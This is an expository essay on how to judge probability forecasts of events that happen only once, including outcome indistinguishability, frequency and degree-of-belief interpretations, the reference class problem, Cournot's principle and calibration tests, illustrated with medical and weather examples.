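# Outcome indistinguishability: when is a forecast of an unrepeatable event valid?

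## Forecasts of events that happen only once

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome the forecaster does not know, such as rain tomorrow, the repayment of a loan, or a patient's survival. With a coin or a die, the number seems easy to interpret because anyone can throw again and count the results. Tomorrow's weather and a particular patient's survival can each be observed only once, and statisticians and philosophers have long argued over what would make a forecast of such an event valid. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), by the theoretical computer scientists Dwork, Kim and colleagues, introduced a criterion of the same name, which forecasts satisfy if no procedure in a stated class can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the forecasts.

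The question matters because hospitals, lenders and courts increasingly rely on software that produces such numbers. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Harvard, discussed it in a Simons Foundation public lecture, *Fairness, Randomness, and the Crystal Ball*. According to its abstract, without an answer "we cannot even specify the goal of an ideal algorithm".

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that the chance of surviving five years is 30%. The patient's survival would not prove the doctor wrong, since a 30% chance allows for it, nor would the patient's death prove the doctor right. A single outcome can contradict a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

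A single outcome can be evidence for one forecast over another. If one doctor gives a patient a 70% chance of survival and another gives 30%, the patient's survival is mild evidence for the first forecast, which made survival a little over twice as probable. But by the same reasoning 80% fits better than 70%, and 100% fits best, so the forecast that best fits one outcome is always a certainty that nobody could have had beforehand. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, asks whether 0.6 is a better forecast than 0.4 once the event has occurred. It does score better under proper scoring rules, the formulas statisticians use to grade probability forecasts. With squared error, a common choice, 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.16 and 0.4 a penalty of 0.36. Höltgen replies that these rules exist to compare forecasters over many forecasts, and that comparing two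 isolated numbers does not validate the method behind either.

The doctor's 30% probably came from counting outcomes in a group of patients. Mayo Clinic's *Cancer survival rate* explains that the overall five-year survival rate for bladder cancer is 77%, meaning that 77 of every 100 people with the disease are living five years after diagnosis. The rate describes a group, and Bowel Cancer Australia, a patient organisation, warns that survival statistics "can't tell what will actually happen to you". It is still easy to treat a group's figure as an individual's. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that the risk is different for each woman. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018), a survey of the subject by the statistician Philip Dawid, examines her case. The figure apparently came from a genetics company's website, which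 gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes, so the upper limit for a group became her own estimated risk.

### Four meanings of "valid"

People disagree about what a 30% chance of rain means. Dawid recounts a survey of pedestrians in five cities in which several thought it meant the share of meteorologists who expect rain, and one woman in Berlin thought it meant the share of clouds that are black. Specialists are more careful, but they too can mean at least four different things when they call a forecast valid.

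Most people would probably call a forecast valid if it equals the event's true probability, which presupposes that the event has one. After the raid on Osama bin Laden's hiding place, Barack Obama called it "a 55/45 situation" because nobody had been able to say definitively that bin Laden was there. But whether he was there was settled before anyone estimated it, so the true probability, if the phrase means anything, was 0 or 1, and 55% was wrong either way. That seems harsh on a sensible estimate, and some statisticians prefer to give up the idea of a true probability. David Spiegelhalter, quoted in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), holds that in most circumstances a numerical probability does not even estimate an underlying "true" quantity. Dawid declines to have his forecasts judged as estimates of objective individual risks, on the grounds that nobody knows the values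 of those risks and that no such risks exist.

Forecasts are coherent when they are consistent with each other and with the rest of what the forecaster believes. A doctor who gives a patient a 30% chance of surviving five years should give a 70% chance of death within five years. The same doctor cannot give a 20% chance of surviving two years, since everyone alive after five years was alive after two. Anyone can check this without waiting for an outcome, but that is also the weakness of the standard. A doctor who gave every bladder cancer patient a 30% chance of living five years, and a 70% chance of dying within that time, would be coherent even though 77 in 100 went on to live.

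The obvious complaint against that doctor is that the numbers are wrong on average. Forecasts are calibrated if, among the events given probability v, about a share v occur. Of 100 patients given a 30% chance of surviving five years, for example, about 30 should survive. Anyone with the records can check this. Calibration is useful because, as Höltgen stresses, a person who faces many such cases can work out how many will go each way, though not which ones. But calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and very different sets can have it. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated there, and so is one with a crystal ball who announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Their forecasts for any particular day differ by 50 percentage points.

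A forecast might also count as valid as long as the evidence has not refuted it. Calibration is one test that forecasts can fail, and a sceptic can devise others. Checking only the odd-numbered days, for instance, refutes the constant 50% forecast. Dawid is willing to call forecasts "valid", provisionally, once they have passed a suitable set of such tests. Validity then depends on which tests are used, because a stricter test may refute a forecast that passed an easier one. Outcome indistinguishability is a notion of validity of this kind.

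### Some notation

Most of the terms below come from Dwork and colleagues. The individual is the single case a forecast is about, such as this patient. The representation, or record, consists of the facts about the individual that the forecaster can see, such as age, tumour stage and a blood count. A predictor is a rule that gives every record a number from 0 to 1. A printed table with one survival rate for each tumour stage is a simple predictor. The symbol for a predictor is p̃ (read "p-tilde"), and for the patient above p̃ is 0.3.

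Nature is a name for whatever process produces the real outcomes, here the course of the disease and its treatment. The process need not be random. The symbol p* stands for Nature's probability that an individual with a given record has the outcome 1, which here means survival. If the record determines the outcome, p* is 0 or 1. Forecasters never observe p*, only who lived. Anyone can draw an outcome from a forecast, though, by tossing a coin that lands on 1 with the forecast probability p̃. For the patient, that coin comes up "alive" about three times in ten.

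### Why more detailed records make matters worse

When records are coarse, a frequency can replace the missing probability. If patients are sorted by tumour stage and age band, each type contains hundreds or thousands of people, and the forecast for a new patient is the share of that type who survived. Dwork and colleagues point out that modern predictors use much more detailed records, such as a patient's genome-wide risk factors or a borrower's online transactions. When every record is unique, there are no matching cases from which to calculate a frequency. Even 33 yes-or-no items allow more than 8.5 billion different records, which is more than the number of people alive.

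Dawid considers a man called Sam and his risk of dying within the next 12 months. An insurer can look up people of Sam's age and sex, then narrow the group to those who share his smoking habits, diet and exercise level. Each step makes the group more like Sam but smaller, until it contains "just Sam himself". The frequency of death in a group of one is either 0% or 100%, and it is known only after the year is over. Ignoring some of the details gives a larger group, but the frequency then depends on which details are ignored. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

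Richer data may bring the forecaster closer to p*, but the fact that the data uniquely identify each person is not enough to show that they have. Dwork and colleagues observe that a genome uniquely identifies everyone on Earth except identical twins, but does not determine whether a person can repay a loan.

Good forecasting is also possible when every record is unique. Höltgen gives the example of weather simulations with measurements so fine that no input, and perhaps no forecast, ever recurs. One can still add up a year of forecast probabilities of rain and compare the total with the number of wet days, though nobody can supply a frequency for a particular day.

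### Random or predetermined

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary Nature in which p* is 1 for half of all patients, who will survive, and 0 for the other half, who will not, so no outcome is random. If some marker in the records separates the two halves, a forecaster can use it to forecast almost perfectly. But if no feasible examination of the records lets anyone guess a patient's half appreciably better than by tossing a coin, the best available forecast is 1/2 for everyone.

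In a second Nature, every p* is 1/2 and a fair coin decides each case on the day. In both worlds, a patient picked at random from a very large population has outcome 1 with probability 1/2, and for two patients, each of the four possible pairs of outcomes has probability 1/4. Among a thousand patients in either world, about 500 survive, give or take 16 or so, with no pattern among the survivors that anyone can detect. Outcomes are settled in advance in the first world and by chance in the second, but the results look the same. Dwork and colleagues note that observers with limited computing power would not notice if Nature switched from one to the other.

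The forecast of 1/2 for everyone is coherent and calibrated in both worlds, and no feasible test refutes it. It equals the true probability in the second world but is off by 1/2 for every individual in the first.

Patients with identical records would provide evidence to tell the two worlds apart. Two such patients always have the same outcome if outcomes are predetermined, but only half the time if outcomes are coin tosses. A sample of 1,000 patients contains 499,500 pairs. If there are 10,000 equally common records, about 50 of those pairs match, and all 50 would agree in the predetermined world, compared with about 25 in the coin-toss world. If there are a billion equally common records, the chance of even one match is below one in a thousand. The threshold is near the square of the sample size, which matches a theorem in *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021). A method free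 of assumptions may be able to narrow down individual probabilities when there are far fewer possible records than that, but not when there are many more.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied statistical methods that learn from a sample and then report, for a new individual, a range meant to contain p*. Barber proved that if the range is right 90% of the time whatever Nature is like, and no record ever repeats, it must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The proof uses the two worlds above. Since the data cannot rule out that the new individual's outcome was fixed in advance, the range has to allow for the fixed value too. In a population where p* is 0.3 for everyone, Barber's formula gives the range an average width of at least 0.83, even though p* can only lie between 0 and 1. A larger sample does not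 lower this minimum. Statisticians get narrower ranges by making assumptions, typically that similar records have similar probabilities, and those ranges are reliable only if the assumptions hold.

The hidden rule can also be simple. Suppose the outcome depends only on whether a weighted sum of the recorded measurements is positive or negative. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about how the measurements vary together, a sample of a certain constant times the number of measurements is too small to tell such outcomes from coin tosses with more than a 2/3 chance of being right.

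These results concern limited samples and limited observers, but a theoretical result is more general. A system is deterministic if its present state fixes its future. According to *Are deterministic descriptions and indeterministic descriptions observationally equivalent?*, every random process has a deterministic counterpart that gives the same predictions, and many deterministic systems have a random counterpart. Höltgen notes that interpretations of quantum mechanics that disagree about determinism are also empirically indistinguishable. Better instruments can also make events look less random. In the 1960s, the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette outcomes better than the usual odds, and they used it successfully in casinos, while the same wheel remained a game of chance for the other players.

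Outcomes alone cannot show whether chance exists. Rothblum, in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, calls Nature's true probabilities "unknowable". Dwork and colleagues' definitions of outcome indistinguishability apply in the same way whether the true probability, p*, is strictly between 0 and 1 for everyone or always 0 or 1.

A forecast of 30% can make sense even in a world without chance. Dawid compares forecasters who have different amounts of information about the same days. Suppose one has ordinary weather records and another knows enough to foresee every shower. If both use their information properly, then among the days when the first puts the probability of rain at 30%, the second puts it at 100% for about three in ten and 0% for the rest.

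## Two established answers: frequency in a comparable group, and degree of belief

When a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of survival, the number may be the survival rate in a group of similar patients, which anyone with the records can check by counting. Or it may express how strongly the doctor believes that this patient will survive. Dawid calls a theory "groupist" if it treats probability as basically an attribute of groups, and "individualist" if it treats it as an attribute of single cases. It is hard for a groupist to get from the group to advice for one patient, and hard for an individualist to explain what a belief about one patient has to do with the number of patients who survive.

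### Probability as the frequency in a group

The mathematician Richard von Mises confined probability, in his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, to events that repeat, such as games of chance, and to attributes that occur in a large population. His basic notion is the collective, an endless sequence of observations. To study mortality, for example, he takes a large group of healthy 40-year-old men and writes 1 for each who reaches his 41st birthday and 0 for each who dies before it. In practice, the share of ones varies only slightly once the sequence is long, and the value it settles on is the probability of survival within that collective.

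A sequence can have a stable frequency and still be predictable. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, half the entries are ones, but a gambler who bet only on every second entry would always win. Von Mises therefore also required that the frequency stay the same under any "place selection", a rule that picks entries by their position and the results before them, such as "take every game that follows two losses". He based this requirement on gamblers' failure to find any such rule that beats a fair casino game.

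Under this definition, a single event has no probability. Von Mises declined to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth. He did not see this as a defect, since physicists also use the word "energy" more narrowly than other people do. Critics pointed out that real sequences of observations are finite. He answered that real straight lines are finite too, but geometry still needs infinite ones.

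Yap's *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now* recounts von Mises's best-known example. Mr. X is 40 and has bought life insurance at the normal premium after a medical examination. Of the men in that class, 11 in 1,000 died in their forty-first year. Von Mises calls it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr. X therefore has a 0.011 probability of dying within the year, because 0.011 is a property of the class.

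An insurer can accept this because it doesn't need to know which men will die. If it covers 10,000 such men, it can expect about 110 deaths, give or take ten or so. If it pays £100,000 for each death, it needs about £1,100 per policy to cover the claims. The number can also be checked, since a rival with the same records would arrive at the same 0.011. Yap, a statistician who thinks students should learn the frequency definition before any other, compares probability to the length of a pipe, which we measure rather than assign. Yap thinks a doctor who tells someone "You have a 60% probability of developing diabetes in 5 years" should make clear which group the 60% came from.

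Philosophers are less keen on the frequency view than statisticians. *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) starts from an apparent consensus among philosophers that the view is dead, and tries to revive it using physics. In Hubert's version, a long-run frequency counts as a probability if almost all possible starting conditions of the physical system would lead to it. For instance, nearly all starting conditions for a long series of coin tosses lead to heads about half the time. Hubert accepts that this theory doesn't cover some ordinary talk about probability, which needs a different interpretation.

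### One patient, three rates

Patients usually want to know their own risk, but everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose Anna, who is 55, has diabetes and runs marathons, asks how likely she is to have a heart attack in the next ten years. Suppose also that her clinic has followed 10,000 people her age for ten years.

| Group | People | Heart attacks in ten years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone of Anna's age | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
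| People with diabetes | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| Marathon runners | 500 | 5 | 1% |

Anna belongs to all three groups, and a doctor could defend using any of them. The 3% is based on the most data, the 8% accounts for her illness, and the 1% accounts for her fitness. If the clinic offers a preventive drug to everyone whose risk is above 5%, Anna gets the drug only if the doctor uses the 8% figure.

The obvious comparison is with marathon runners who have diabetes. Suppose the clinic has 12 of them. Since only five runners had heart attacks, the number among these 12 could be anything from none to five, or 0% to 42%. If there were none, the doctor would learn very little, because a group of 12 with a long-run rate of 8% would have no heart attacks 37% of the time.

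A statistician would probably fit a model to all the records instead. Compared with the whole population, people with diabetes have 8/3 times the rate and runners have a third of it. Multiplying the population rate by both factors gives Anna a risk of about 2.7%. But it is just as plausible that diabetes adds five percentage points and running subtracts two, which makes her risk 6%, high enough for her to get the drug. Only data on people who have diabetes and also run could show which model is better, and the records include only 12 such people.

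Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives a similar example with two drugs. Doctors may know what each drug does when a patient takes it alone, but when taken together the drugs' effects may add up, cancel out or do harm. Rates can also differ between groups by much more than they do in Anna's case. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller, whose work Devanesan discusses, notes that the rate of heart attack or stroke ranges from less than 1% to over 50% across common subgroups of patients.

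This is the reference class problem, which John Venn raised in 1866 and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach put in its usual form in 1949. Picking the narrowest group does not solve it, because, as Dawid's example of Sam showed, that group is the individual alone. Sometimes there is no narrowest group. Dawid asks how likely a student called Karl is to fail his statistics examination. One can count how often Karl fails other examinations, or how often other students fail statistics. Neither set of results contains the other, and they will usually give different rates.

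Von Mises argued that Mr. X has no probability of his own because he belongs to many different groups. Broad (1937), reviewing von Mises's book, objected that this reason is irrelevant, because von Mises's definition makes one man's probability meaningless even if the man belongs to only one group. Belonging to many groups is a problem for people who, unlike von Mises, want to apply a group's rate to one of its members, as most doctors do.

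### Probability as degree of belief

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined probability as one person's degree of confidence that an event will happen, at a given moment and with given information. Statisticians call this personal probability. It doesn't require a comparable group, so it applies as easily to Anna's heart, tomorrow's rain, or whether Napoleon existed. Two doctors with the same records can give Anna different probabilities without either having made a mistake. People who accept this definition also hold that there are no unknown probabilities to discover, because a doctor who has to bet will settle on some number.

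Since confidence is hard to observe, de Finetti measured it by bets. A doctor who gives a patient a 30% chance of surviving five years should regard £30 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the patient survives that long, and should be willing to buy or sell at that price. Suppose the same doctor gives the patient only a 20% chance of surviving two years, and so will sell a two-year ticket for £20. An opponent with no medical knowledge can then guarantee that the doctor loses money, by selling the doctor the five-year ticket and buying the two-year one. These trades leave the doctor £10 down. If the patient dies within two years, neither ticket pays, and if the patient lives for five years, both pay and the payments cancel out, so the doctor loses £10 in either case. If the patient dies in between, the doctor also owes £100 on the two-year ticket and collects nothing on the other,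 for a total loss of £110.

De Finetti and the British philosopher Frank Ramsey each showed that if people's probabilities obey the ordinary rules, no set of bets at their own prices guarantees them a loss. This is the main argument for coherence, and it applies to a single patient who will never have a match in any record.

A scoring rule can replace bets, which doctors rarely make on their patients. The best-known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. A doctor who says 30% gets a penalty of 0.49 if the patient lives and 0.09 if the patient dies. Suppose the doctor really is 30% confident of survival. Saying 30% then has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while saying 50% has one of 0.25 and saying 0% has one of 0.30. In general, the expected penalty for announcing q is 0.21 + (q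 − 0.3)², so it is lowest when the doctor announces the 30% they believe.

Statisticians call a rule proper if, as here, forecasters expect to do best by announcing what they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the same doctor would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%, and so would do best to tell the patient that there was no hope.

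The Brier score also gives a reason to be coherent that does not involve betting. Suppose a doctor gives a 30% chance of survival and a 60% chance of death, which add up to only 90%. The two penalties total 0.85 if the patient lives and 0.25 if the patient dies. Forecasts of 35% and 65% would have lowered these totals to 0.845 and 0.245. The coherent pair has a lower total penalty in both cases, so the doctor could have known in advance that it was better.

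Neither argument involves p*. Believers in personal probability see no gap here because, like Dawid, they do not regard the doctor's 30% as an estimate of a true value. In their view, one can ask whether the doctor's beliefs are consistent with one another, whether they take account of the evidence, and how the doctor's forecasts have scored over the years, but there is no further question about whether 30% was the right number for this patient.

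They can still learn from frequencies. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may give heads a probability of 50%, but would hardly stick to it after 75 heads in 100 tosses. If they started out thinking every long-run frequency equally likely, the rules of probability give 76/102, or about 75%, for the next toss. De Finetti proved a more general result. Suppose people think the order of the results in a long series doesn't matter, a judgement he called exchangeability. Then, to be coherent, they must be certain that the frequency will settle down to some value, and be ready to adopt that value as their probability for each single toss if they learn it.

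Exchangeability is a weaker condition than the identical circumstances that frequentists require. A class may contain strong and weak students, but a teacher who does not know which are which can treat them as exchangeable. This does not work for Anna, because her doctor knows that she has diabetes and that she runs. The doctor has to decide which patients to treat as exchangeable with her, which is the reference class problem again.

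Dawid's own view is close to de Finetti's. To assess whether a prisoner called Cain will commit a violent act if released, he would consider everything he knew about Cain and others and ask what odds he would accept in a bet on it. The proportion of people like Cain who commit violent acts would influence his answer, but would determine it only under strong conditions such as exchangeability.

The main objection to personal probability is that coherent beliefs can be wildly wrong. Devanesan's example is a person who is 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow and 1% sure that it will not. The two numbers add up to 100%, which is all de Finetti requires. This person would probably lose a lot of money tomorrow, but no opponent could guarantee the loss in advance, so the betting argument does not rule out the belief. Evidence can improve beliefs, as with the coin, but only if people's earlier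 beliefs let them learn from it. Somebody who was certain from the start that the coin was fair would still say 50% after 75 heads, and would still be coherent.

Many philosophers therefore add a requirement. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, people who know an event's objective chance should be exactly that confident that it will happen. The principle helps only if events have objective chances and people can find them out.

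### Propensities and medical risk

Karl Popper thought that events do have probabilities of their own. In 1959 he proposed that probabilities are propensities, or tendencies of a physical set-up to produce one outcome or another. Dawid compares the idea to the propensity of a lump of arsenic to cause death, which the arsenic has whether or not anyone eats it. If Popper was right, Anna has a tendency to have a heart attack, whatever her doctor believes and whichever group the doctor looks up, and p* could stand for that tendency.

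It is hard to say how anyone would measure this tendency except by counting heart attacks in a group. Philosophers also point to a logical difficulty called Humphreys's paradox. In probability theory, if rain on Tuesday has a probability given Monday's weather, then Monday's weather has a probability given rain on Tuesday. But rain on Tuesday has no tendency to bring about Monday's weather, so it seems propensities cannot simply be probabilities.

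Fuller argued in 2020 that doctors should do without propensities and treat an individual patient's risk as a degree of belief. In a group where 3% of people have a heart attack within ten years, the members' propensities may differ widely. But a doctor who knows only that a patient belongs to the group can reasonably be 3% confident that the patient will have a heart attack in that time. Fuller added that this view makes room for clinical judgement.

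Devanesan agrees about the doctor who knows only the 3%, but points out that doctors usually know more. Anna's doctor knows of three rates, and calling the answer a degree of belief does not help the doctor choose between them. Devanesan thinks the doctor should first estimate Anna's propensity from a model of what causes heart attacks, and then adopt that estimate as the degree of belief. If nobody knows how two relevant causes interact, then no particular degree of belief is rational.

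Devanesan is right that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't tell us its value. But the proposed remedy, a causal model, depends on the same records. To build one for Anna, someone has to find out whether the effects of diabetes and running multiply or add, and there are still only 12 patients to learn from. Anna's doctor also has to offer or withhold the drug whether or not any degree of belief is rational. A follower of de Finetti would say that this decision reveals a probability above or below 5%.

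### Does every interpretation have this problem?

The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability. As Devanesan reports it, his argument about degrees of belief is a dilemma. If beliefs only have to be coherent, a person is free to expect the sun to explode, and it is unclear why anyone should be guided by such beliefs. If beliefs also have to respect the evidence, someone has to decide which evidence counts and how, which is the same choice a frequentist faces in picking a group.

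Other interpretations of probability face the same choice. The classical interpretation, which is the oldest, counts equally possible cases. Dawid notes that for two coins one can list three cases (no heads, one head, two heads) or four (by keeping the coins apart), so the probability of two heads is either 1/3 or 1/4. The theory doesn't favour either list, and most people prefer the four cases because they know how coins behave. Propensities depend on the conditions that produce the outcome, so one must choose whether these include only Anna's age or also her diabetes and her running. An account can avoid the problem by not restricting which probabilities to assign, but then it gives no guidance on assigning them.

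Höltgen separates two versions of the problem. The first is about what exists. If every event has exactly one true probability, it is hard to explain why different groups yield different numbers. Hájek's solution is that probabilities are always conditional. Mortality tables can give one probability that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is an Englishman of 50 with consumption, and a different probability given something else about him, without contradiction. The second version is about what to do, and conditional probabilities do not solve it. Anna's doctor has three correct conditional probabilities and still has to make a single decision about the drug.

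### Probabilities as the output of a method

Höltgen's recent proposal is meant to unite the two established views. It treats every probability as the output of a prediction method. The method consists of an abstraction, which is a choice of which facts about the situation to use, and a predictor, which turns those facts into a number. In a weather forecast, the abstraction is a set of measurements and the predictor is a computer model. A gambler who gives each face of a 20-sided die a probability of 1/20 uses only the symmetry of the die and ignores the table, the croupier and the movement of the hand. Thorp and Shannon's roulette device used an abstraction other than symmetry, and gave different probabilities for the wheel than symmetry would.

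Angelina Jolie's 87% also came from a method, presumably a table of rates for women with her mutation. Höltgen thinks her doctors were right to call the result her own risk, as long as everyone understands that people construct such a risk rather than discover it. Dawid notes that by 2015 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that 55–65% of women with a harmful mutation in the same gene would develop breast cancer by the age of 70. So even after a doctor has settled on a reference class, there can be more than one probability. Two predictors likewise gave Anna 2.7% and 6% from the same facts about her.

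Höltgen considers a method good if it is calibrated in a broad sense, meaning that its forecasts for a set of events add up to the number of events that occur. For example, a year's rain forecasts should add up to the number of wet days. Frequentists recognise the special case in which all the forecasts in the set are equal, so each must equal the frequency. Höltgen shows that calibration can also support decisions, since forecasts calibrated on the right sets let people work out in advance how well a policy will serve them overall.

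The condition also yields the rules of probability without any bets. Suppose a doctor's forecasts for many events add up to the right total, and two of them are a patient's chances of dying within two years and in the three years after that. If the doctor replaces these two with one forecast, the chance of dying within five years, the number of events that occur stays the same, because the patient can die in only one of the two periods. So the total stays right only if the new forecast is the sum of the two old ones. De Finetti derived the same rule from the wish to avoid a sure loss.

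Höltgen's conclusion that there are no true probabilities to find will appeal to believers in personal probability, but he does not need their degrees of belief, since a simple machine can measure, calculate and act on a probability without believing anything. Unlike de Finetti, he also has an argument against the person who expects the sun to explode: that forecast came from a method, and a method that gave such events a 99% probability every day would be wrong every day.

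A method that has worked may not continue to work, but Höltgen offers a mathematical reason for some confidence that it will. Suppose a method's forecasts are too high by 0.2 on average over a large set of cases. Of all possible samples of 500 cases from the set, fewer than 0.4% would show an average error below 0.05. A method that bad is therefore unlikely to produce a good record over 500 cases, provided that the 500 are a fair sample of the cases to come. Patients at one clinic may not be a fair sample of patients at another.

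Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. This settles part of the question for Anna. Giving everyone a risk of 3% is calibrated over all 10,000 patients, but it predicts 24 heart attacks among the 800 with diabetes, and there were 64. A doctor who cares about patients with diabetes has good reason to reject it. Among the 12 marathon runners with diabetes, the multiplying model predicts about a third of a heart attack, and the adding model predicts about three-quarters of one. Only a surprisingly high number of heart attacks in so small a group could refute either model with much confidence.

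## Judging forecasts by whether tests refute them

Suppose five of the 12 marathon runners with diabetes at Anna's clinic have had heart attacks. The multiplying model gave each of them a risk of 2.7%, and at that risk five or more runners in a group of 12 would have heart attacks about once in 110,000 times. Almost any statistician would drop the model, even though the result is still possible under it, just very improbable.

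Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation. In 1934 he recognized that probability statements seemed to be irrefutable, which by his own standard put them outside science. No finite run of tosses contradicts the claim that a coin lands heads half the time. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, and in a long enough series we should expect it to. Yet physicists regularly tested and rejected probability statements.

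Popper also saw that, without some restraint, people could use probability to explain even the law of gravity as a coincidence. They could say that particles move at random, and that in a universe that lasts long enough there will be a period in which they all happen to move as the law requires. No observation could refute this. Popper therefore proposed, as a decision about method, that scientists should never explain an effect they can reproduce as an accumulation of accidents. All the gas in a container might by chance gather in one half for a moment, but a physicist who saw this once could not make it happen again. If the physicist could make it happen at will, they would reject the probabilities that made it a rare accident.

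### Cournot's principle

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot had suggested a similar remedy in 1843. Cournot's principle is the prediction that an event of very small probability will not happen. If it does happen, we reject the theory that made it so improbable. Shafer (2010) writes in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* that this seems to be the only way to test a probabilistic theory. Cournot even equated the physically impossible event with one of "infinitely small probability", in a passage that Shafer quotes elsewhere.

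The principle applies only to an event that somebody singled out beforehand. Without that restriction it would be absurd, because some ticket always wins a lottery, even if ten million are sold and each has one chance in ten million. But if a newspaper printed the winning number the day before the draw, we would have reason to doubt that the draw was fair.

Shafer allows that an event can also stand out without being named in advance, for instance because a plausible rival theory makes it likely. Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey, drew lots to decide which party came first on the ballot, and the Democrats won 40 of 41 draws. If the draws were fair, they would do that well about once in 50 billion times. Nobody had named this event in advance, but it is what a dishonest clerk would produce.

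A critic who names many events has to set a stricter limit for each. If the critic names 100 events, each with a stated probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one occurs may be as high as 10% even if every stated probability is right. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 for each event, that chance is at most 1 in 1,000. No single limit is correct. The mathematician Émile Borel, who called Cournot's principle the only law of chance, thought people could neglect larger probabilities in everyday life than on the scale of the Earth or the cosmos.

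Shafer points out that Cournot's principle gives no direct meaning to a probability of 40%. But a theory that assigns 40% to each of 10,000 independent events also assigns a probability above 99.99% to between 38% and 42% of them occurring, which anyone can check. *Cournot’s principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024), a recent restatement, derives the link between probability and frequency in this way. Von Mises defined probability as frequency, but for Cournot's followers the match between the two is a consequence of the theory, so they can also apply probabilities to events that do not repeat.

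The philosopher Donald Gillies brought this idea into Popper's framework in the 1970s. He argued that falsifiability, not a definition of probability, should link probability to experience. He proposed a "falsifying rule" for when scientists may neglect a small probability, and so should treat a theory as refuted if an event it made very improbable occurs.

The mathematician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms call Cournot's principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy", in a passage that Shafer quotes. They are right that improbable events can happen, but a forecaster's critics don't have to deny that. The critics need a rule for when to stop relying on a set of forecasts, and a rule can be worth following even if it makes them abandon good forecasts one time in a thousand.

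### A hundred events that each happen once

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 70% to each of 100 different events, such as rain in Leeds on Tuesday, a certain patient surviving the year, or a certain borrower repaying a loan. None of these events can happen twice. If the forecasts are right, about 70 of the events should occur, but only 50 do.

Whether 50 is surprisingly few depends on how much the total varies by chance. An event with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, so each event here adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance for 100 events is 21, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 4.6. A total of 50 is 20 below the expected 70, or about 4.4 standard deviations. If the forecasts were right, a total of 50 or fewer would come up about once in 45,000 times. Critics who announced this test beforehand can reject the forecasts.

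The events need not be similar or have equal probabilities. If the forecaster had given 90% to half of them and 50% to the rest, the expected total would still be 70, but the variance would be 50 × 0.09 + 50 × 0.25 = 17. A total of 50 would then be 4.9 standard deviations below the expected total.

Suppose the forecaster makes only the forecast for Leeds, and Leeds stays dry. The forecast gave dry weather a 30% chance, so this is no reason to reject it. A test with ten forecasts of 70% is not much better. If five of the ten events occur, the same share as before, the result is weak evidence, because five or fewer would occur about 15% of the time even if the forecasts were correct. Even the test with 100 events refutes the forecasts only as a set. It does not show which of them were wrong, and the one for Leeds may have been excellent.

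The calculation assumes that the events are independent. Suppose the forecaster makes all 100 forecasts on the same day, about loans in one town. If the town's main employer then closes, many borrowers will default for the same reason, and a total of 50 is much less surprising. This problem goes away if the forecaster makes the forecasts one at a time and learns each outcome before the next, because someone who still gives the next loan a 70% chance after seeing the first defaults could have allowed for the closure. Dawid and Vovk describe this step-by-step test in *Prequential probability*. The tester adds up p(1 − p) until the sum reaches a level chosen in advance, then checks whether the total error is too large for the bell curve.

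### Why a coherent forecaster expects to pass

Weather forecasters work one day at a time and learn each outcome before the next forecast. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid asked how such forecasters should regard their own calibration. A Bayesian holds coherent degrees of belief and updates them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in.

Dawid's criterion is broader than checking the days with a 30% forecast. A tester may pick any set of days, such as all Mondays or all days that follow rain, and compare how often it rained on those days with the average forecast for them. The tester can use everything that has happened so far to decide whether to include the next day, but has to decide before seeing that day's weather. Otherwise the tester could include only dry days and fail every forecaster who gave any of those days a chance of rain.

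Dawid proved that if the tester's set grows forever, coherent forecasters must be certain that they will pass, meaning that they give probability 1 to the event that the gap between the share of rainy days and the average forecast shrinks to zero. In the forecaster's own opinion, the expected error of each forecast is zero, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The variance of each error is at most 1/4, so the average error over n days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000.

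Dawid thought this was a serious problem for coherence. Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not, and that over many days the maximum exceeds it 80% of the time. Anyone else would advise the forecaster to name higher temperatures. But a coherent forecaster regarded each of these events as a fair coin toss, independent of the ones before, and so sees the record as extraordinary bad luck and no reason to change tomorrow's forecast. Coherent forecasters therefore give probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, although in practice few forecasters are well calibrated. This conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that one should not give probability zero to anything that could happen.

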